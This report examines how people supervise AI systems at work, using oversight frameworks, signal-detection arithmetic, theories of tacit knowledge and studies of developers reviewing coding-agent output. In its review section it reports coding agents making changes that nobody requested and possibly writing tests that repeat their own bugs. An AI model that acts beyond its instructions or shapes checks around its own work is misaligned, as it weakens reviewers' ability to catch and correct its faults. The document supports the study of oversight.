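# Supervising AI at Work: What the Role Demands and How Junior Staff Can Learn It

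## What a supervisor of AI does

When an organisation gives a task to an AI system, it usually keeps a person responsible for the result. For example, a radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, or a programmer reviews code written by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks of many steps on its own). A supervisor of AI is a person who is responsible for checking an AI system's work and can correct, reject or stop it. The output is whatever the system produces for checking, such as a diagnosis, a draft, a code change or a decision.

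Researchers and regulators mostly call this activity human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from an interdisciplinary seminar, defines it as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The framework stresses "deliberate" because an organisation has to assign the role to someone and train that person. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (EDPS, 2025), from the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, concentrates on the period before an output takes effect, when a person can still prevent harm.

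The popular phrase "human in the loop" covers several roles. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human prevents accidents; the debate on autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the use of force; and machine learning, where the human's feedback trains the model. Someone who clicks "approve" on an agent's request may be filling all three roles at once while trying to get their own work done.

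### Forms of supervision

Supervisors may approve each output, monitor a running system, review samples afterwards, or take over when the system fails. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish these roles mainly by what happens if the supervisor does nothing. When a supervisor must approve every output, nothing goes out without them, whereas a monitored process keeps running unless the supervisor interrupts or changes it. An older scale of automation puts these two arrangements one level apart despite this difference, with the computer acting only on approval at one level and allowing a limited time for a veto at the next.

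Approving each output soon becomes less effective, even though it looks like the strictest arrangement. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying attention to what they approve. The material behind each request, including the agent's written reasoning, plans, tool choices and instructions to those tools, also accumulates faster than anyone can read it. Baum and Laux conclude that a person who approves as a matter of routine is not overseeing anything, even if no output can take effect without their approval.

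Monitoring avoids the queue of requests. An operator may watch a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard and step in only when something goes wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this requires some way of telling a bad action from a merely unusual one. Some systems act too fast for anyone to step in. Nobody can veto a car's emergency braking, for example, but a person can set its sensitivity beforehand and adjust it later.

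In after-the-fact review, the supervisor reads logs or samples of finished work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who did this for three months. An AI learning assistant talked to 159 statistics students, and the tutors' job included commenting on at least five of the conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer, who wanted to establish the quality of the feedback first, used it to update the assistant only once. A new filter for choosing conversations made the task more stimulating, but the tutors still could not tell whether their comments had an effect. Supervisors can use this kind of review for large volumes of work because they don't have to keep pace with the system. However, students have already read any bad answers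 by the time the supervisor reviews them, so the review can improve only later answers.

Taking over is the most demanding form, because the supervisor has to do the work. It depends on unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the AI switched off, and on recognizing when to take over. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over difficult cases. A system may register high uncertainty and still carry on, because its designers gave it no way to pass the case to a person.

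### The steps of the job

Whatever form supervision takes, Gaube and colleagues describe it as a loop in which the supervisor monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, then watches the effect of the intervention. The supervisor first has to know what a good result looks like. This requires domain knowledge, meaning knowledge of the work itself (medicine, law, programming) rather than of how the AI works. Some of it may be tacit knowledge, which a skilled person uses but cannot fully put into words. An editor who senses that a paragraph is wrong before finding the fault is using tacit knowledge, and could not easily write it down for a trainee.

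*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows where the later steps break down. In an experiment, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the researchers had planted a defect that passed the supplied automatic checks. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. The researchers then traced 71 of these tasks step by step.

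| Step reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| A check aimed at the task's own requirements | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28, or 39%. One task shows why so many checks found nothing. The agent had to write code that kept a running total of a member's charges, and the planted defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, and testing a cancelled charge, though sensible, would not. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero, but a person has to think of that test.

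So noticing a problem takes more than attention. The largest drop in the table is from tasks where the participant checked anything at all to tasks where they checked something relevant. Diagnosis is a separate difficulty. In five tasks, the participant produced evidence that revealed the defect but did not see what it meant. Participants were usually unaware that they had failed. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

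A supervisor decides whether to intervene by weighing the harm of letting an output through against the harm of stopping it. A radiologist who spots a false positive has to judge whether it endangers the patient before overriding it. Intervening takes both permission and skill. In four of the programming tasks, the participant recognised the defect but failed to repair it. When the person who notices a fault cannot fix it, the right intervention may be to stop the process and pass the case on.

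### Domain experts and oversight specialists

Two kinds of people supervise AI: domain experts, who use their knowledge of the field to judge individual outputs, and oversight specialists, who are trained to detect failures in AI systems. Gaube and colleagues place them at different layers of a hospital. The radiologist corrects the report on one patient, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the system performs. A compliance officer may use the same reports to demand that the developer retrain the model. The radiologist and the safety officer cannot easily do each other's jobs, because the radiologist sees one scan at a time and will hardly notice that errors have become slightly more common in one group of patients, while the safety officer sees only the error rate and cannot read the scan.

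Expertise in a task does not automatically make someone good at supervising it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked 12 experienced graders from psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Most started regrading every test by hand and comparing marks, which they later called inefficient. One blamed the layout of the answers for a return to "old habits". On reflection, the groups preferred to focus on selected cases, such as full marks, zero marks and students close to failing. The workshops did not measure how many errors either approach would catch.

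In the programming experiment, by contrast, participants who knew the field better did better. Self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents was not associated with success. These percentages are rough because the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven members and all participants rated their own skill. Still, they suggest that familiarity with AI tools does little to make up for not knowing the work.

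If that is right, it matters how supervisors acquire and keep their domain knowledge, and AI may interfere with this in three ways. Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone once had. For example, a doctor who reads fewer scans without AI may get worse at reading them. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the practice tasks. It mainly concerns junior staff, who have no earlier competence to fall back on. Mis-skilling is learning an AI system's errors as if they were correct, and a trainee who does this may feel fully competent.

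### Conditions for effective supervision

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight. The supervisor needs the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because they regard it as something that makes the conditions easier to meet, though they doubt that an incompetent supervisor could meet them at all. In practice, an organisation setting up the role has to make sure the supervisor has information, power, competence, time and motivation.

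Information has to reach the supervisor in a usable form. A warning sign helps only if the system displays it and the supervisor notices it and reads it correctly. A supervisor may also have power in name only. The EDPS observes that operators may hesitate to override a system for fear of the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. Similarly, Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let a bad output pass because they doubt they could justify rejecting it.

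Time is easier to observe. Participants in the programming experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference is presumably time spent repairing the code, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped the others catch the defect. Motivation suffers when the work is dull or when roles conflict. A hiring manager who has to find the best candidates and also guard against unfair rankings may have to choose between the two duties.

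Even a willing supervisor can fall into automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that this is especially likely with a reliable system, because the supervisor can then reasonably pay attention to other things.

### Catch rates and false alarms: a worked example

Two numbers describe how well a supervisor sorts good outputs from bad. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs the supervisor identifies as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs the supervisor rejects. Neither means much alone, since a supervisor who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that a test that scores only catches rewards suspicion.

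In an invented example, a supervisor with a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 4% checks 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The developer then improves the AI until only 5 in 1,000 are wrong, and the supervisor's two rates stay the same.

| | 50 wrong outputs | 5 wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 30 | 3 |
| Wrong outputs missed | 20 | 2 |
| Correct outputs rejected | 38 | about 40 |
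| Share of rejections that are mistaken | 56% | 93% |

With the better AI, 2 errors get through instead of 20, but the supervisor contributes less. With 50 wrong outputs, the supervisor catches 30 and mistakenly rejects 38 correct ones, so checking is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a mistaken rejection, leaving the supervisor's wages aside. With 5 wrong outputs, the threshold rises to about 13 times. A missed brain haemorrhage easily exceeds that, but a clumsy sentence in a routine letter probably does not. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that teams of humans and AI often do worse than the AI alone, and predicts that the gap will widen as AI improves.

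The supervisor could try to compensate by being more suspicious. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to supervision. The theory distinguishes between the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones and the readiness to reject outputs. The usual measure of ability is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Here d′ is 0.25 − (−1.75), or 2.0. A more suspicious supervisor with the same d′ might catch 80% of errors, but the false alarm rate would rise to about 12%. With 5 wrong outputs, the supervisor would catch one more error but mistakenly reject some 80 more correct outputs.

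A better AI also gives its supervisor less practice at catching errors. At 100 outputs a day, the weaker AI makes five errors daily, and the supervisor catches three. The better AI makes one error every two days, so catching three takes two working weeks. In those two weeks the supervisor also raises about 40 unfounded objections, and may learn from them to stop objecting.

The rarity of errors also makes a supervisor's performance hard to measure. If a supervisor catches 30 of 50 errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from about 45% to 74%. If they catch 3 of 5, it runs from 15% to 95%. A supervisor with a true catch rate of only 30% would catch at least three of the five about one time in six. An employer who wanted to judge a supervisor on 50 real errors would have to wait for 10,000 outputs, and would need someone else to find the errors the supervisor had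 missed.

A seeded error is a known mistake placed among real outputs to train or test a supervisor. Seeding gives the supervisor practice at finding errors and makes it possible to measure how many they catch. But it also makes errors more common than in ordinary work, so a supervisor who expects them may be more alert than usual. The results apply to ordinary work only to the extent that the planted mistakes resemble the ones the AI really makes.

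## Theories of why checking may require tacit knowledge

In the programming experiment above, advanced programmers fixed more of the hidden defects than beginners did. The result doesn't show what they knew that the beginners lacked, or whether a beginner could have learnt it from a manual. Research on industrial automation, skill and medical diagnosis, most of it decades older than current AI, offers an answer. Together, these studies support the argument that people cannot properly supervise work they have never done. How far the argument holds depends largely on the kind of fault the supervisor is looking for.

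### Bainbridge on what automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about operators of process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor the system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it fails.

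Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Because physical skills fade without use, someone who has spent years watching an automated plant may handle the controls like a beginner. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. They need more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong by the time they take over.

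Bainbridge made a similar claim about knowledge. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault has to devise a response from an understanding of the process, and this understanding "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". She argued that trainees who are taught it only in the classroom will not understand or remember much of it, because they have no practical task to connect it to. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills, though she had no data on those generations.

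Monitoring is also hard. Vigilance studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Keeping a log does not solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also have to know what the process should be doing at each moment. Bainbridge thought they would need "special training or special displays" for this, which suggests that having run the plant by hand is not the only way to prepare.

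### Polanyi on what experts cannot tell

Michael Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gives a reason why classroom teaching might fall short. People know how to ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular movements without attending to them. Concentrating on those movements would disrupt the ride.

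Polanyi's examples of recognition are closer to supervision than the bicycle is. People can recognize a familiar face at a glance, but any description they gave would fit millions of others. The British police used a file of 550 facial features to assemble likenesses from witnesses' memories, and the resulting picture was still only one clue among others. Polanyi thought medical diagnosis worked the same way. Students can read about a disease's symptoms in a textbook, but they can't use that knowledge until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside. He also cited experiments in which people were shown nonsense syllables, some of them followed by an electric shock. The participants came to expect the shocks at the right moments, but when asked which syllables came before the shocks, they named the wrong ones.

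Polanyi argued that instructions always leave a gap, which pupils close by discovering through their own effort what the teacher could not tell them. He was answering the objection that people teach skills and so must be able to put them into words. A checklist for supervisors has the same gap. "Check that the penalty is proportionate" helps only someone who can recognise a disproportionate penalty. Polanyi conceded that analysis can narrow the gap. Motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and learners benefit if they then put the movements back together.

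Polanyi also claimed that all understanding is tacit, including the understanding of an ordinary sentence. In that sense, a novice uses tacit knowledge just to read the checklist, so the broad claim cannot show that supervisors need experience. Only the narrower claim about diagnosis and similar skills is relevant to whether they do.

### Pattern recognition and illness scripts

Medical researchers have studied diagnosis in more detail. According to *‘Tell me what you know’* (Valente, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), studies in the 1970s found that doctors and medical students reasoned in much the same way. Both formed hypotheses within moments of meeting a patient, but the doctors' hypotheses were better. Researchers then turned to how doctors organise what they know. *A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise* (1990) proposed that expertise rests on "illness scripts", mental descriptions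 of typical or actual patients with little about the underlying biology but much clinically useful detail. A script covers who tends to get the disease, what goes wrong in the body, and which signs and symptoms follow.

*Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a young woman who comes in holding the left side of her head and says the headache started slowly. The doctor thinks of migraine at once, and expects severe, throbbing pain and sensitivity to light. If she also has a fever, her symptoms no longer fit migraine, so the doctor thinks of a brain abscess and begins a slower, deliberate search for an explanation. Someone with no script for migraine would write down the fever as one more symptom. Noticing a mismatch like this may be how an experienced supervisor senses that an output is wrong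 before finding the fault.

Evidence suggests, but does not prove, that scripts come from practice. *On Acquiring Expertise in Medicine* (Schmidt and Boshuizen, 1993) describes students who first gain causal knowledge about disease and then turn it into scripts through real cases. In *The role of illness scripts in the development of medical diagnostic expertise* (Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1998), participants who had seen more patients with a disease named more of the circumstances that make it likely, but they may also have read more about it.

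Valente and colleagues asked students at seven Brazilian medical schools to type everything they knew about two diseases, with five minutes for each. For chronic lung disease, the median number of correct ideas was 3 among first-year students, 10 among third-years and 14 among fifth-years. Most of the difference appeared around the third year, when students start seeing patients, but they also start courses on each organ system that year. The difference could therefore come from seeing patients, the courses or both. Only about one student in eight took part.

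Lubarsky and colleagues accept that teachers cannot simply transfer their own scripts to students, but they still recommend classroom methods, such as having students work through varied cases and explain their reasoning to themselves. They also advise experienced doctors to think aloud. They consider the clinic the best place to develop scripts.

### The argument step by step

These ideas combine into the following argument:

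1. Automation leaves people to deal with the failures that its designers did not foresee or could not handle.
2. To recognise a failure, a supervisor has to know what a good output would look like in that case.
3. Experts cannot put all of this knowledge into words, so manuals and checklists contain only part of it.
4. People acquire the rest by practising on real cases and finding out how they turned out.
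5. They can get this practice only by doing the work.
6. A supervisor must therefore have done the work, and must keep doing some of it, because unused skills fade.

Bainbridge supports the claims about leftover failures and fading skills, Polanyi supports the claim about what experts cannot put into words, and the medical research supports the claim about real cases. Economists have built on similar premises. For example, *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models novices who acquire tacit knowledge by working alongside experts.

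The weakest premise is that people can get the necessary practice only by doing the work. One of Polanyi's own examples counts against it. A taxonomist learns to identify insects by classifying thousands of specimens and having a teacher correct mistakes, which is practice at judging things rather than producing them. Lawyers get practice at judging clauses by drafting them, but they might also get it by reviewing other people's drafts and learning which ones later caused disputes. The premise is more convincing for supervisors who may have to take over and do the work themselves.

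### Checking can be easier than producing

Supervisors can check some answers without a feel for the work, even answers they would struggle to find themselves. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes most people a while, but they can quickly confirm that 83 times 97 works. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language. A trainee can look up a cited case in a minute to see whether it exists.

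Each of these checks settles a narrow question, though. The proof checker confirms that the conclusion follows, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. The trainee who finds the case also has to decide whether it supports the argument. The supplied tests in the programming experiment did not cover refunds. Checking is easy once someone has specified what to check, but writing that specification may take experience that the check itself does not require.

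Bainbridge also inferred from this that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster and more accurately than a person, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. People can only judge whether its decisions seem "acceptable". She called this impossible, because the organisation brought in the computer on the grounds that human judgement was not good enough. Her conclusion is too strong for much of the work people now give to AI. A contract or a code change stays the same while someone reviews it, so the reviewer can run tests, look things up or ask a colleague.

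All this checking can take more time than it saves. Bainbridge cites a study in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

### Whether someone else can put the knowledge into words

Even if experts cannot explain what they know, someone else may be able to work it out by watching them. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this using 700 real mathematics tutoring conversations in which a pupil aged roughly six to eleven had made a mistake. Expert teachers had written how they would have replied. The language model GPT-4o turned examples of these conversations into written guidance.

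The researchers then asked five groups of 85 to 99 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics to reply to five such mistakes. One group had no guidance, and another used a three-step method that earlier researchers had drawn from interviews with expert tutors. The other three each used a different version of guidance from GPT-4o, which had been given the conversations for two of the versions. The model's guidance narrowed the gap between novices and experts more than the method based on the experts' own account did, but only when it was drawn from the conversations.

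This result supports Polanyi's view that experts cannot fully explain what they do. It also weakens the inference that novices can learn the unexplained part only through practice. But the novices were writing short replies to children, which is a different task from spotting faults in someone else's work, and the guidance mainly captured how experts phrase their responses. The method also needs a record of experts at work, which an organisation will stop producing if AI takes over the task completely.

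### Learning a field by talking to its practitioners

The sociologist Harry Collins spent years among physicists who were building gravitational-wave detectors, without building one himself. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) calls what a person can learn this way "interactional expertise", which is the ability to converse expertly about a practical skill without being able to practise it. People who can do the work have "contributory expertise".

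*Expertise revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2016) reprints an exchange in which Collins found an untested assumption in a physicist's argument, using knowledge he had gained largely through conversation. The physicist, Barry Barish, led LIGO, which was planning detectors four kilometres long. Barish argued that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the necessary level, and that the extra length would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used "power recycling", an arrangement that the large detectors would need in order to have enough light. It had not. Barish agreed that the new arrangement could introduce noise that the prototype had not shown, but he considered this a matter of hard engineering work and no threat to the design. Finding untested assumptions of this kind is much of what a supervisor does.

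Collins and Evans also use an "imitation game", in which judges question a practitioner and a non-practitioner and try to tell from the answers which is which. After nearly a decade of immersion, Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist, though the organisers had banned mathematical questions and edited out stylistic clues. Collins and Evans think that managers of technical projects, reviewers of grant applications and coaches who never played the sport rely on the same ability. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on their work, gives the example of an architect who can recommend tiles without ever having laid any.

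Critics have questioned how useful interactional expertise is. In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World reviewer would rather have a technical paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist with interactional expertise, because analysing data, calculating and getting equipment to work are central to science. The ban on mathematical questions makes this objection more serious for supervision, where the error may well be in the calculation. A reviewer in American Scientist complained that the theory does not specify how much interactional expertise is enough.

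This route is also slow for employers. It took Collins most of a decade and depends on practitioners who are willing to talk. If AI does the work and the practitioners retire, trainees lose the people they could have learnt from. Collins and Evans consider reading a poor substitute, and warn that a clear explanation of a science can make readers feel they understand it when they do not. An AI system's fluent explanation of its own output could presumably have the same effect on a supervisor.

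### Failures that experience does not reveal

Experience of the work helps people catch only the faults that are visible while doing it. Gaube and colleagues note that catching errors depends on how detectable they are as well as on the overseer's ability. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a sepsis prediction system that hospitals were already using. Outside researchers found that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians can recognise an obvious contradiction at the bedside, but nobody had noticed in routine use that the system's risk estimates had become unreliable across the whole group of patients. An oversight specialist could find this by comparing predictions with outcomes, which takes statistical skill but little experience of treating sepsis. Someone who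 knows the disease would still have to define which patients had it.

Experience can also mislead. When a case closely matches a script, the doctor assumes the remaining features without asking about them. In an example from Lubarsky and colleagues, a doctor who is satisfied that a patient has migraine assumes that sleep relieves the pain. This is efficient when the features normally occur together. Precise legal language and genuine citations usually occur together in human work, because a lawyer careful enough to write precisely is careful enough to check the citations. But an AI system can write equally precise language about a case that does not exist, so a trainee who looks up every citation may do better than a partner who relies on the feel of the draft. Bainbridge described a similar problem in control systems, which can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is out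 of control. She wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who had studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who had studied skilled decisions in the field, agreed on when intuition deserves trust. It depends on whether the environment is predictable enough and whether the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. A supervisor who has reviewed human drafts for twenty years has had the opportunity to learn how people go wrong, but may have had little chance to learn how an AI system does. Its errors are rare, nobody reports most of the ones that get through, and the developer may replace the model before the pattern becomes familiar.

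Doctors face a similar problem when they move between hospitals. According to *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry*, where clinicians train and which patients they see there determine the scripts they can use.

### Sorting the faults in one contract clause

In an invented example, a small company is buying a payroll service for £10,000 a month under English law, and its lawyer asks an AI system to draft a clause limiting each side's liability. The draft caps each party's total liability at "the Fees paid in the twelve months before the claim" and excludes liability for loss of data. It makes an exception for breaches of confidentiality "under clause 14".

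| Fault | What is likely to reveal it |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality is in clause 15 | Checklist: look up every cross-reference |
| The contract defines "Charges", but not "Fees" | Checklist: search for every defined term |
| The clause lacks an exception for death or injury caused by negligence, which English law does not let a business exclude | Checklist: compare with the standard exceptions |
| If the service fails after two payments, the cap is only £20,000 | Experience of projects that failed early |
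| Loss of data is the main harm that a payroll failure would do to this buyer | Experience of what such failures cost |
| A cap that looks even-handed favours the supplier, because the buyer's main duty is to pay | Experience of negotiating or disputing such clauses |
| The supplier had agreed to a higher cap by phone | Having been on the call |
| The AI system favours suppliers in most of its drafts | Comparison of many drafts |

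A careful trainee could calculate the £20,000, but the experienced lawyer thinks to ask what would happen in the second month. Once the lawyer has pointed this out, the firm can add "work out the cap for a failure in the first month" to its checklist, and the next trainee will find the problem without having experienced one like it. So a fault can move from the experienced lawyer's part of the table to the checklist's, as Polanyi's remarks on motion studies would suggest. The checklist still omits faults that nobody at the firm has met or put into words, and as it grows, someone has to decide which entries matter for each contract.

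Catching the last two faults requires the right information rather than a checklist or long practice. A trainee who took notes on the call will catch the wrong cap, which a senior partner who was not on the call will miss. Both may miss the bias towards suppliers if they see only a few drafts.

### When the claim holds

Supervisors are most likely to need tacit knowledge when nobody can specify in advance what makes an output acceptable and when the fault is visible in a single output. They must also have had reliable feedback as they gained experience, and the AI's mistakes must depart from the patterns they learnt. A badly judged liability cap may meet all these conditions. An invented citation does not meet the first, since anyone can look it up, and a gradual drift in risk estimates is not visible in a single output.

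Whether supervisors need to have done the work themselves depends on what they must do after finding a fault. Those who have to repair the output or take over from the system need to be able to do the task and to have done it recently. For those who only accept or reject outputs, practice at judging real cases or long immersion among practitioners might be enough. Theory alone cannot settle whether it is. Researchers would need to compare how well people who have done the work and people who have only learnt to judge it detect faults that no checklist covers.

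## Interviews and workplace data on how people supervise AI

Researchers have studied everyday supervision of AI mostly in software development, where AI agents were adopted early and the tools record who reviewed what. They have used interviews and surveys to learn how people describe their own checking, and company records to measure how often people checked, though the records don't show how carefully anyone read. None of these sources can show what share of errors people caught, because nobody in these workplaces knew how many errors there were.

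### What developers do before, during and after a run

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) look most closely at the work of supervising AI in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. In July and August 2025 they interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents professionally, 12 of them daily. Thirteen had at least seven years' programming experience. The developers described four kinds of supervisory work, two of which come before the agent writes anything.

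They first set limits on the agent. One developer kept a list of things it must never delete, and another kept a file of standing instructions about the project, which he called "the most important asset". Others left the default settings alone. Many felt they had little control over the agent, perhaps because they relied on individual prompts rather than standing instructions. One used an agent that another team had set up, and thought that team had probably chosen the model.

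The developer and agent then draft a plan, the developer corrects it, and they split the job into small pieces. If the agent keeps misunderstanding the task, the developer may write the crucial lines by hand. Planning is meant to avoid repairs later, since a plan is easier to change than code. Knowing how much to spell out is difficult, because at some point explaining the task takes longer than doing it.

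Hardly anyone watched the agent run. On production software, most people gave it tasks that took about a minute or less, so they could wait for the result. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as a run that went on too long. One developer found that correcting an agent midway did not work, so he stops it, rewrites the prompt and starts again.

The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's finished code. They read the changed lines, run tests and ask for corrections. One developer reads every line, because colleagues rely on him to know exactly how the code works. Another lets the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing is hard because they didn't write the code, and one developer spent a long time working out how to make a change as small as a font size. They also have to review the code again after each correction, since the agent may have altered something else.

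The oversight loop described earlier starts when there is something to monitor. These developers had already done much of their supervising by then.

The sample is narrow. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. Most had generous budgets, and all were regular users. The researchers also asked what people did before, during and after a run, and these questions helped produce the four categories. The lack of monitoring is the finding most likely to become outdated, since it probably depends on tasks that finish in a minute.

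### Shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts that developers use because they cannot read everything.

Some developers judge the agent's plan instead of its code. One developer looks at the plan, objects if he dislikes something, and ignores what the agent does in between. This works only if the agent keeps to the plan. Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 software professionals in Bangladesh for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, and all 20 had seen an AI tool make changes they had not asked for.

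Developers also treat passed tests as proof that the code is correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people could guarantee that the tests captured everything the product manager or designer wanted. That is hard to guarantee, as the refund defect in the earlier programming experiment showed. If the agent also writes the tests, it may repeat its mistake in them, for example by testing that a refund leaves the balance unchanged.

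A third shortcut is skimming. One developer glances over the names and inputs of the new functions, then checks that the agent's changes match its explanation of them. This check can catch a stray change, but not a misunderstanding that affects both the explanation and the code.

The riskiest shortcut is to trust the agent in areas the supervisor doesn't know well. One developer said she usually has to trust the model when it uses a library she has never used. Another released a feature written in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit", but he may not have known enough to recognise a fault.

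Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems a fair explanation of why people use them. Whether a shortcut is safe depends on how many faults people miss when using it, and interviews cannot establish that.

### How many developers say they check

Jahan and colleagues also surveyed 137 software professionals in June 2026. In the survey, 89.8% said they always or often verify AI-generated code before using it. To check the code, 78.1% said they review it manually and 46.0% said they use automated tests. About a third said they write additional tests or have a colleague review the code.

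Respondents probably verify less often than these figures indicate. When asked how often they verify, 3.6% answered rarely or never, but on a later question about methods, 10.2% ticked "rarely validate". Most (63.5%) agreed that developers may rely on AI-generated code without proper testing. Respondents may be overrating their own habits or judging their colleagues too harshly. The researchers recruited through social media and professional networks, so the sample may also overrepresent people with strong opinions about the tools.

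Checking AI-generated code did not guarantee understanding it. Asked about problems they had experienced, 64.2% of respondents selected reduced understanding of generated code. The same percentage said AI had significantly helped them learn new concepts. Both can be true because someone can learn what a technique is for without following how the agent used it in a particular program. Of the 20 interviewees, 16 said it was hard to work out the reasons behind AI-generated code.

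The volume of output makes this worse. One interviewee generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days, and after two weeks of reviewing it he still had not opened every file.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on what reviewers did, rather than what they said. It covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the product.

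The company roughly reached the target after ten months. By then it labeled about 90% of changes as AI-authored. The number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of proposed changes | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
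| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages do not account for the growth in volume. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end. On that scale, the number with a commented human review rose from about 39 to 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and handled the extra demand by approving changes without comment. The number of changes that no colleague reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. Some of their authors may have read the code closely themselves, but the records would not show this.

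The records also measure only elapsed time, not the minutes anyone spent reading. AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a final decision than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision. He and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers engaged more with these changes, though some of the extra time could have been spent waiting.

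Average waits fell because more changes bypassed commented review. The company did not clear the backlog by reviewing faster. Before the surge, nine in ten merged changes that received a commented review were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

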